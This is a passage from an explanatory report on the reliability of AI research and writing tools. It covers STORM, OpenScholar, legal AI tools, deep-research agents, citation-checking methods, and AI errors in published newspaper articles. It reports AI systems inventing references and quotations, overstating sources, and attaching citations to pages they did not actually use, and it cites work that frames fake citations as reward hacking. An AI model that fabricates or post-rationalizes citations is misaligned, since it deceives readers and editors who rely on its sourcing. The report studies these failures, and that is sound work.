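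For each perspective, a model playing a writer interviews a model playing an expert for up to five rounds. The expert answers from web pages, after a filter removes sources that Wikipedia's guidelines treat as unreliable. STORM then outlines the article and writes it section by section.

The researchers tested STORM on 100 subjects with recent Wikipedia articles, which they kept out of the search results. STORM collected about 100 different sources per article. It found 54 without the perspectives and 40 without the back-and-forth of the interviews, even though the number of questions stayed the same.

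All this extra material made the articles only slightly fuller. They mentioned 14.1% of the people, places and other named items in the human-written versions, compared with 12.6% for a simpler system that also used retrieval and an outline. Articles written without retrieval mentioned 5.1%, and a single search for the topic raised that to only 7.6%. The largest gain, to 12.6%, came when the simpler system also searched for each section heading and wrote section by section.

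Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared 20 pairs of articles from STORM and the simpler system. They considered 70% of STORM's articles well organised, against 45% of the others. They also rated STORM higher for coverage, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and they saw no improvement in verifiability. All ten thought STORM would help them prepare an article.

Seven of the ten editors said the system's articles sounded emotional or lacked neutrality. One article used the word "significant" 17 times. Shao and colleagues attribute the tone mainly to the retrieved web pages, many of which were promotional. One editor conceded that a source supported a flattering sentence about a film but thought the sentence didn't belong in an encyclopedia. Checking each statement against its source would not catch this kind of bias. A reporter who uses such a system to draft from company announcements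 could produce an accurate article that reads like an advertisement.

The editors also complained of invented connections between unrelated facts. In a separate automated check, citations supported about 85% of STORM's sentences. Most of the rest stretched or misworded a real source. For example, STORM wrote that the Crimean Bridge was completed in June 2020. According to its source, the bridge opened to freight trains that month and had carried passenger trains since December 2019.

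### OpenScholar: a library instead of the open web

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. The system splits the papers into 250-word passages, ranks the most promising ones twice and gives the best ten to the model. The model drafts an answer, lists up to three improvements, searches again if something is missing and finally checks its citations.

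Without retrieval, 79% of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine did not exist. A small version of OpenScholar, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, cited no nonexistent papers, because it can only cite passages it has been given. Those passages may still not support the sentences that cite them.

On 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o alone scored 45.0 out of 100 for correctness, a measure that also rewards completeness. Plain retrieval raised this to 52.4, and the full OpenScholar process raised it to 57.7. Ranking mattered most, since without the second ranking pass correctness fell to 52.4 and the citation score fell from 39.5 to 22.9. The citation score combines how many statements have a supporting citation with how many citations are relevant. It may be too strict, because it ignores support from a citation in the next sentence.

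For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, going from five retrieved passages to ten improved correctness, but adding more made both correctness and citations worse. A version the researchers trained for the task handled up to 20 passages.

Sixteen experts compared AI answers to 108 questions with answers that other experts had spent about an hour each writing. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answers 70% of the time, but GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time, mostly because OpenScholar covered more. OpenScholar's answers were also 2.4 times as long as the human ones. When the researchers shortened 50 of them to about the same length as the human answers, the experts still preferred them or rated the two equal in 75% of cases.

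*Nature* published the study in February 2026. The researchers caution that such systems can't fully automate reviews of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026). News would probably be harder. A library of papers changes slowly and every item is labeled with its authors and date, while a search for a breaking story may return old pages, rewrites and conflicting reports.

### Legal tools that still hallucinated

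Legal publishers made much stronger claims for retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to that tool and two from Thomson Reuters, and marked the answers by hand. They registered the questions in advance so they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

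| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 34% | 49% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. The LexisNexis claim was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as being in force, and linked to the judgment that had struck it down.

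Westlaw's tool often found relevant material and then misread it. In one answer, it said a court had recognised the property rights of players in an online game, when the court was only describing what the defendant had said. Misreading caused just 3% of errors in the Stanford news test, probably because a news article usually states the fact in question, whereas a judgment sets out arguments that the court may reject. Reports of trials, public inquiries and parliamentary debates could mislead a model in the same way.

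Ask Practical Law AI searched a much smaller collection, written by the company's own lawyers. It left more questions unanswered than Lexis+ AI did but hallucinated about as often, so using a trusted collection did not guarantee reliable answers.

The researchers chose difficult questions, and LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool by the time they published. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to legal tools in 2026, but they disprove the claim that retrieval alone had solved the problem.

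### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent plans its own searches, sometimes more than a hundred, and writes a long report with citations. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven such systems write about 100 subjects in December 2025. Each subject had a new Wikipedia "Good Article", a grade that editors award after a review.

No system included more than 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles, partly because even two good human articles would include different facts. But the systems also tended to miss precise details. For an article on parasitic ants, all of them left out exact figures such as gene counts.

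In the best reports, the cited pages supported about 67% of the statements. Between 3% and 7% of statements contradicted the page they cited, so most unsupported statements went beyond their source without conflicting with it. Paywalled pages may have supported some of these. Between 8% and 25% of statements contradicted Wikipedia.

Reports from Google's agent became much easier to verify between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but hardly more accurate or complete. The share of supported statements rose from 42% to 67%, while conflicts with Wikipedia stayed at about 8% and coverage of Wikipedia's facts slipped from 31% to 29%.

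More searching may even leave claims less well supported by their sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on two models' tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150 and had another model check each cited claim. As the limit rose, the share of claims that their sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

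OpenScholar also had trouble with extra passages, which fits the direction of this result, but the size of GPT-5.4's drop is doubtful. In the researchers' main test, the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. The method may also penalise long reports, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A paragraph of the model's own analysis can therefore count as several failed citations.

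Extensive research does not ensure balance either. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked agents leading questions on debated subjects and called an answer one-sided if it did not include statements both for and against. By this measure, 55% of GPT-5's deep-research answers and 95% of Copilot's were one-sided, though the deep-research modes sounded less overconfident than ordinary AI search. A reader trying to understand a political dispute could easily mistake a long report with dozens of links for a complete one.

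In the error analysis by Yu and colleagues, an agent based on Step-3.5-Flash added unsupported material to 80 of 100 reports, and in 23 it overlooked conflicting evidence or relied too heavily on one source. An agent based on GPT-5 added unsupported material to 25 reports and mishandled evidence or sources in these ways in 10, but it strayed from the user's request in 51. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have favoured the GPT-5 agent.

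Scores for the same product vary widely between evaluations. Wang and colleagues found support for 28% of the statements from Perplexity's deep-research mode. DeepTRACE found support for only 2.5%, while *DeepResearchEval* (2026) judged 59% of its statements correct. The evaluations used different questions, dates and rules for matching claims to sources, and a statement can be correct even if its citation doesn't support it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other evaluations that disagree. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% in one, while the best system in the other scored 65% for citation quality.

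*DeepResearchEval* also raises the possibility that longer reports are less accurate, but its own results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most statements, about 87 per report, and had the highest share correct, at 77%. DeepSeek's agent had almost the same share correct with 25 statements per report.

### What improved, and at what cost

| System and comparison | False statements | Support from sources | Range of material | Cost |
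| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STORM, against simpler retrieval | No separate measure | No gain: editors' ratings of 3.80 and 3.85 out of 7 | About 100 sources, against 54 without perspectives | Up to 30 interview questions per article, each needing its own searches |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o, against GPT-4o alone | Correctness up from 45.0 to 57.7 | Citation score up from 0.1 to 39.5 | Experts' coverage rating up from 4.06 to 4.38 out of 5 | 5 cents per question, against 0.6 cents |
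| Legal tools, against GPT-4 | Fewer hallucinated answers, but still 17–33% | Included in the hallucination rate | No measure | 18–62% of answers incomplete |
| GPT-5.4 with up to 150 tool calls, against 2 | No measure | Down from 79% to 17% | No measure | Up to 75 times as many calls |

OpenScholar is the only system here that improved on all three outcomes, and it had a curated library and a ranking model trained for the subject. With GPT-4o, it cost about eight times as much per question as GPT-4o alone but was still cheap. The small version cost 0.3 cents per question and scored 51.1 for correctness, while the rival system PaperQA2 cost between 30 cents and $2.30 and scored 45.6.

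Time is probably a bigger obstacle for a newsroom than money. A longer answer with more sources takes longer to check, and the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated most, also gave the longest answers.

### Ways to widen the search

Asking differently worded questions has the clearest evidence behind it, since STORM's use of different perspectives nearly doubled the number of sources. In the maternity ward example, an assistant could search separately for the views of the health authority, the midwives, the patients and whoever sets the budget. *DIVERGE* (2026) describes a system that does this in rounds. It records the queries, documents and viewpoints it has already used, picks a new viewpoint and rewrites the query to match. When it ranks the new documents, it favours those that differ from one another and from earlier ones.

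An older formula, maximal marginal relevance, shows how such a ranking works:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the software has already chosen one copy of the authority's press release. A second copy has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95, so it scores 0.45 − 0.475 = −0.025. The union's statement is less relevant, at 0.7, but its similarity is only 0.3, so it scores 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 and is chosen next. If λ were 1, similarity would not count and the second copy would be chosen instead. The formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true, so a fringe website would benefit from being different as much as the union does.

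Another method is to search for differences of opinion directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) tested retrieval from documents enriched with information about the opinions they express. Among 20 retrieved documents, the spread in the strength of sentiment rose by 21% when the system searched by meaning, and by 27% when it also matched keywords. A wider spread helps with questions about how people see the closure, but it doesn't guarantee new facts or more independent outlets.

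Translating the question into the local language and searching in both languages would give the newspaper with the budget documents a chance to appear. Shao and colleagues have only proposed this for STORM, which they tested in English. The Stanford news test suggests it could help, because search added about half as much accuracy in Hindi as in English. But translation can misspell a name or drop a qualifier, and it can't help if the search engine has not indexed the local newspaper.

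A limit on passages per outlet prevents one publisher from filling the prompt. OpenScholar similarly allows at most three passages per paper, so its ten passages must come from at least four papers. Asai and colleagues tested the system without its ranking, feedback and citation steps, but those tests do not isolate the effect of the limit. The stage that applies the limit also favours frequently cited papers, which shifts the selection back towards well-known work.

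For news, a limit on pages per newspaper would still admit all three reprints of the health authority's press release, and so would a limit per owner if the newspapers belonged to different companies. Only a limit per original source would work reliably, and to apply it the software would have to identify which pages copied which.

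## How much do citation checks help?

Citation checks are good at catching links to pages that don't exist, but less reliable at judging whether a real page supports a statement. In one experiment, the share of GPT-5.1's links that were dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% when it used a link checker. But when researchers used five tools to check whether the citations in the same AI answers supported the statements, the share that failed ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the tool.

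A citation can fail in four ways. Suppose an assistant writes that a hospital's maternity ward will close in May and links to a newspaper article.

| Question | How the citation could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Does the page exist? | The newspaper never published such an article |
| Does it support the statement? | The article reports the closure but gives no date |
| Did the model use it? | The model took the date from its training and added the link afterwards |
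| Is the page right? | The article says May, but the ward will close in June |

A statement can be true and still have a bad citation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, gives an example in which the AI correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion but linked to a page that had never existed. In another example, the link was real, but the AI report said that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, when the regulator's page gave the date as 3 November.

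### Invented links and references

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a check on links from ten AI systems. The researchers counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, the systems invented 3–13% of their links. The rate was 10.7% for two deep-research agents together and 4.8% for the other eight systems. Some of the links counted as invented may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

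Three models then answered 435 questions with access to the link checker. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown of the final answers gives higher rates for invented links alone, 1.8% for GPT-5.1 and 0.5% for Gemini, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, still had 7.5% dead links because it kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. The checker also could not classify 10–20% of the final links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors.

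This experiment measured only whether links worked. A model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a live one, even if the new page doesn't support the statement.

References to books and papers often have no link, so software checks them by searching databases for the title. This catches invented works but can miss real ones cited with false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found a reference with a real title and the correct venue, but every author listed was wrong.

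Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some real references never match a database, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. By August, invented references made up 0.2–0.4% of all references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which holds mostly social science and law papers. Among biology preprints that were later published, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

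Papers with an invented reference are still uncommon, but their number is growing quickly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a *Lancet* study that found at least one invented reference in about 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* explains that these references are easy to miss because they fit the topic, follow the correct format and name real researchers.

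Business reports have the same problem. Hale (June 2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication by the consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations, and that the AI-detection company GPTZero was warning of a rise in invented citations.

A failed search does not prove that a reference is fake. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) rechecked 75 references that its software had classed as hallucinated, and 8 were real. Checkers also accept fakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) put the share of AI outputs with an invented citation at 50.6%, or 56.3% after correcting for fakes that the checker had passed as real.

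Retrieval from a fixed library largely avoids invented references, as OpenScholar showed. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 citations from a medical search tool and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the tool's medical claims.

### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support:

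citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that give support / all citations

Suppose an answer has 10 statements and 12 citations. Six statements have full support, three from one citation each and three from two each, so nine citations are useful. Another three statements each have one citation that doesn't support them, and the last has no citation. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%.

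If an editor removes the three useless citations, precision rises to 100% but recall stays at 60%. If the editor also deletes the four unsupported statements, recall rises to 100%, but the answer loses 40% of its statements, some of which may be true. An assistant could also raise recall by attaching dozens of links to every sentence, but this would lower precision.

Liu and colleagues have a special rule for citations that support only part of a statement. For example, if a sentence claims that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol, and cites a separate page supporting each claim, they count the sentence as fully supported and both citations as useful.

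A study in early 2023 put 1,450 questions to four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and had people judge the answers. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines with the most accurate citations gave the answers people found least useful, perhaps because they copied more text from the pages they cited. With only four engines, this pattern could be a coincidence.

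### How much of the text has support?

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), published before the study appeared in a journal in 2025, describes SourceCheckup, an automatic check of medical answers. The researchers asked five models 1,200 questions and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Models without retrieval often gave links that didn't work. GPT-4 with retrieval avoided that problem, but no source it listed supported about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator, but the source covered only the newer type.

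Onweller and colleagues checked the citations in research reports from 14 models in three steps. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But in the final step, only 39–77% of citations led to a page that supported the facts. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page could therefore easily trust the report too much.

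In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, citation precision was 79% for GPT-5's deep-research mode and 31% for its ordinary web search. Sometimes the assistant's own list of sources included a page that supported the statement, but the assistant cited a different one.

Two tests of Google's AI Overviews seem to disagree. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims from March and April 2026 were unsupported. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited page. For another 7%, the researchers' software found no relevant information in the text it could retrieve.

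The startup Oumi ran the other test for the *New York Times*, using 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Oumi used its own AI model to judge whether the links supported the answers, and Google said the study had "serious holes".

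Most of the gap between 11% and 56% could come from the unit of measurement, as with OpenAI's error rates per claim and per response. Xu and colleagues counted single claims, while Oumi counted whole answers. At 11% per claim, the rate for answers with seven independent claims would be 56%. The two tests also used different questions, so the calculation shows only that the figures are compatible.

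| Test | What the researchers counted | Share with support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, four AI search engines | Sentences | 51.5% |
| SourceCheckup, GPT-4 with retrieval | Statements | About 70% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 commercial models | Citations | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 deep research | Citations | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues, Google AI Overviews | Claims | 89% |
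| Oumi, Google AI Overviews with Gemini 3 | Correct answers | 44% |

### An automatic check, step by step

Suppose an assistant writes, "The maternity ward will close in May because the hospital could not recruit enough midwives", and cites the health authority's press release.

1. Software splits the sentence into claims: the ward will close, it will close in May, the hospital could not recruit enough midwives, and this is why the ward is closing.
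2. The software opens the press release and extracts its text. If the page doesn't load, the result should be "unknown".
3. A language model compares each claim with the text. The release supports the first three claims, but it supports the fourth only as the authority's explanation.
4. If a claim fails, the software can look for a better page among those the assistant has already found, and move the link.
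5. The software keeps, corrects, qualifies or deletes each claim. Here it should add "according to the health authority".

The instructions for the third step affect the result. *CompareDR* (2026) tells its AI judge to preserve every date, condition and qualifier, and to count support for one part of a claim as partial. The judge may not use other pages to make up for a bad citation, or treat a page that failed to load as contradicting the claim. A judge with looser instructions might pass the midwives sentence because the release covers the same subject and gives the same reason.

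### When the checker is wrong

Suppose a text contains 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported. A checker catches 90% of those, or 18, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 80, or 4. If an editor deletes all 22 flagged claims, 78 remain, 2 of them unsupported. The unsupported share falls from 20% to about 2.6%, but the text also loses four supported claims.

Real checkers can do much worse. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested several on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already judged. Applying the checkers' error rates to the same 100 claims gives these results:

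| Checker | Good claims deleted, of 80 | Unsupported claims left, of 20 | Unsupported share of what remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 4 | 2 | 2.6% |
| AttrScore-3B | 8 | About 9 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | About 43 | About 2 | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 60 | Fewer than 1 | 3% |

DeBERTa-NLI leaves few bad claims in the text, but only by deleting three-quarters of the good ones. AttrScore-3B keeps most of the good claims but misses nearly half of the bad ones. These are older or small models, and scientific claims are hard to judge, so a newer checker might do better on a news article.

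The same differences explain why the measured share of unsupported citations ranged from 3% to 18%. Goo and colleagues attribute most of the higher figures to strict checkers rejecting good citations. The checkers also flagged different citations, and their agreement was only 0.27–0.30 on a scale where 1 means that two checkers flag exactly the same ones.

Goo and colleagues propose choosing a checker's threshold from examples that people have judged. The checker scores n citations known to be unsupported, with lower scores meaning less support, and software sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of bad citations, the threshold is the score at position k:

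k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and a target of catching 90%, k is 90, so the software flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest example. On average, this catches at least 90% of unsupported citations if the new ones are like the examples. The method doesn't limit false alarms, and a threshold set on easy cases will miss more of the hard ones. A newsroom would therefore need examples from its own articles.

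Tests with planted errors can make a checker look better than it is. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), an AI auditor found every citation that researchers had changed to point to the wrong paper, and it raised no false alarms on the unchanged ones. Some of the planted errors were subtle, but all were definitely errors. In real text, a checker also has to judge unclear cases, such as whether leaving out "provisional" makes a claim unsupported.

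### Before and after correction

A few small trials have measured how much correction helps. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), automatic checking reduced errors by a net 10 in 64 cases and made no correct answer wrong. In the same study, a version of the model Qwen corrected all 33 of its unsupported claims when it received evidence against them, but none when the check returned no information. If this holds more widely, errors will usually remain when the checker can't read the source page.

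*DealsFlow* (2026) examines 20 AI-written investment reports with 240 cited claims. Two reviewers found full support for 84.2% of the claims and no support for 10. They removed or replaced 8 of those 10, which reduced the unsupported share from about 4% to less than 1%. The final count appears to come from subtraction, not a new review, so it would not include any errors that the corrections introduced.

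Citation checks can also improve people's own writing. For *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the author set up a check that blocked publication until every sourced claim matched an exact quotation. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, although the author had read the sources and was under no deadline. One claim contradicted its source and four overstated theirs. The author corrected all five before publication.

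None of these trials used news articles. They suggest that checking and correction can remove many errors, but they are too small to predict how many a newsroom would remove.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

A cited page can support a statement even if the model didn't get the statement from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page influenced what the model wrote. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may write the answer first and then attach any page that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one. In the paper's test, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

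In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a more controlled version on a small open model. When they asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words from this answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

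The citation moved in this way for 9–15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. It almost never moved without the added words. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers did no better.

The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a page. The one-in-seven rate of unfaithful citations can't be assumed to hold for ordinary pages, because the researchers had copied phrases from the answer into the test pages. Large commercial assistants may also behave differently.

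Someone checking a fact needs to know whether the cited page supports the statement more than whether the model used the page. Whether the model used it matters to an editor who wants to know how an error arose. If a model gives a former police chief's name from memory and links to an old article that mentions him, replacing the article will not correct the model's memory. Assistants may also read pages they don't cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) draws on earlier audits to warn against treating the visible links as a complete record of a search.

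### Mistaken pages and missing facts

A claim copied correctly from a mistaken page passes a citation check, and so does each citation to a reprint of the same mistake. Choosing better sources and checking citations solve different problems. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so an assistant can misreport a good newspaper or accurately quote a bad website.

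A check can look for independent evidence instead of relying on the cited page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an agent that picks out the claims that a report's conclusions depend on, searches for other evidence and revises those claims. This may catch errors in the cited page. However, the agent searches the same collection of documents as the system that wrote the report, so it may find the same misleading pages again.

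Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to check. Of the research tools that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited, GPT-5's deep-research mode had the lowest share of unsupported statements (12.5%), yet more than half of its answers on debated subjects were one-sided.

Deleting every claim that a citation checker can't confirm can make an answer more one-sided. If midwives dispute a health authority's explanation, but their objection appears only in a paywalled newspaper that the checker can't open, the checker will delete the objection. It will keep the explanation, which it can confirm in the authority's free press release. Marking the objection as unconfirmed instead would let an editor look it up.

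Finding omissions requires someone to compare the text with the subject as a whole. The reviewers in *DealsFlow* did this and found nine important issues that the AI reports had left out, as well as the problems with cited claims.

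## Do editors catch AI errors before publication?

Editors catch some AI errors before publication but miss many. In a hand check of 100 American newspaper articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated, 41 contained false claims. The technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 AI-assisted stories that its editors had already revised. These figures exclude errors that editors removed before publication, so they don't show what share editors catch.

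### How much AI text newspapers publish

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. They ran each article through the AI detector Pangram, which splits a text into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and labels the whole text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, about 9% in all. The mixed group includes articles labelled only "possibly" or "likely" AI, so part of that 3.9% reflects uncertainty about whether AI wrote the text.

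False alarms probably had little effect on the total. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone was using ChatGPT. At that rate of 0.1%, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms. Missed articles matter more. In the audit of assistants' citations by Allaham and Diakopoulos, Pangram missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. A standard correction allows for both kinds of mistake:

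real share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With 9.1% flagged, a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 69%, the real share is about 13%. This estimate is rough because newspapers differ from the sites in that test, but it follows the advice in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) to treat a detector's score as a noisy measurement rather than a label. Some of the researchers behind the newspaper audit also work for Pangram Labs. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles labelled human but only 392 of 500 labelled AI-generated.

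AI use was very uneven. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000, and 9.3% in smaller ones. A minority of heavy users raised the average for small papers, whose mean share of flagged articles was 8.5% and median share was 2.9%. Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Guest contributors wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces.

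Readers seldom learn that a newspaper has used AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, from 200 newspapers, and found that seven disclosed it. Only 14 of the papers had a public AI policy that they could find, and two of those policies banned AI use. Publishers have a reason not to disclose it, since studies have found that readers consider a text less credible when they learn that a machine wrote it.

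The 9% figure is more than a year old, and no later figure is directly comparable. On AI News Audit's *Updates* page, started in 2025, the researchers report adding articles up to June 2026 and rescoring everything with a newer version of Pangram, but they give no new overall share. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10–11 November 2026 to compare detectors, and Pangram labelled 188 of them as AI. That is about twice the 2025 share, but the sample may not represent newspapers in general. Rates may also differ between countries. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that a language model had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of articles at a few Turkish outlets since 2023, though it used a different detector.

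### Errors in published articles

Russell and colleagues checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found false claims in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. One newspaper's account of its own history said it printed five days a week, when it actually printed two. Another article quoted speakers at a Board of Commissioners meeting, but most of the quotes are not in the transcript.

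With samples of this size, the true rates could be from about 32% to 51% for AI-generated articles and from 2% to 11% for human ones, so the gap is too large to be chance. AI may not be the only cause. Small papers publish more AI text and probably have fewer editors, so their human-written articles may also contain more errors than those of large papers. If the reviewers knew which articles Pangram had flagged, they may have checked those more closely.

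CNET's experience is stronger evidence about editing because its editors are known to have worked on every story. In late 2022, the site began using an AI tool to draft short explanations of financial topics. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders found factual errors in one story, CNET audited all 77 stories and corrected 41. According to its editor-inchief, a small number needed substantial correction, and others had faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. CNET did not audit a comparable set of stories written without AI, and the tool is now very old.

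### Invented quotations

Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026) is a running list of AI mistakes in the media, kept for Press Gazette. In several cases, a reporter took a quotation from an AI tool without checking the original.

In April 2026 the New York Times quoted Canada's opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". He had not said this. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter did not check it against his speech. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* says that a reader looked for the quotation in Poilievre's March speeches and questioned it on Bluesky the day after publication. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks later.

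A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from an engineer's blog post, but the tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases of some of the engineer's words in his notes. He then used these as direct quotations without checking them against the post. The site fired the reporter, who said he had been working while ill.

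The Danish newspaper Berlingske published invented quotations and people in an article about protecting drinking water. Its reporter had used an AI tool to summarise experts' remarks from an earlier article, but the tool never received that article and made up the content. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and suspended the reporter. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that an outside consultant examined the reporter's other articles since the start of the year. The consultant found small errors unrelated to AI in four of them, and no other invented material.

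Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI and truth, had far more editing than a news article. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that 26 quotations still failed later scrutiny. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and says that it altered some quotations. Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, and the other faulty quotations soon came to light.

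Rosenbaum says he and his editors caught the errors that were easy to see, such as dead links, but missed some that read well. This is his own account of the mistake, but it fits the response of one of the people he had quoted, who told The New York Times (2026) that "one might say that about my work, without the quotation marks", but did not recall ever using the phrase. An editor is unlikely to question the style or sense of a quotation that sounds plausible even to the person it is attributed to, and would have to compare it with the original to find the error.

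### Invented books and experts, and a false summary

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelancer had used AI to compile it for King Features, a company that sells content to newspapers. The Sun-Times said its editorial team had not reviewed the section containing the list before publication. Editors would have found the nonexistent books by searching for each title.

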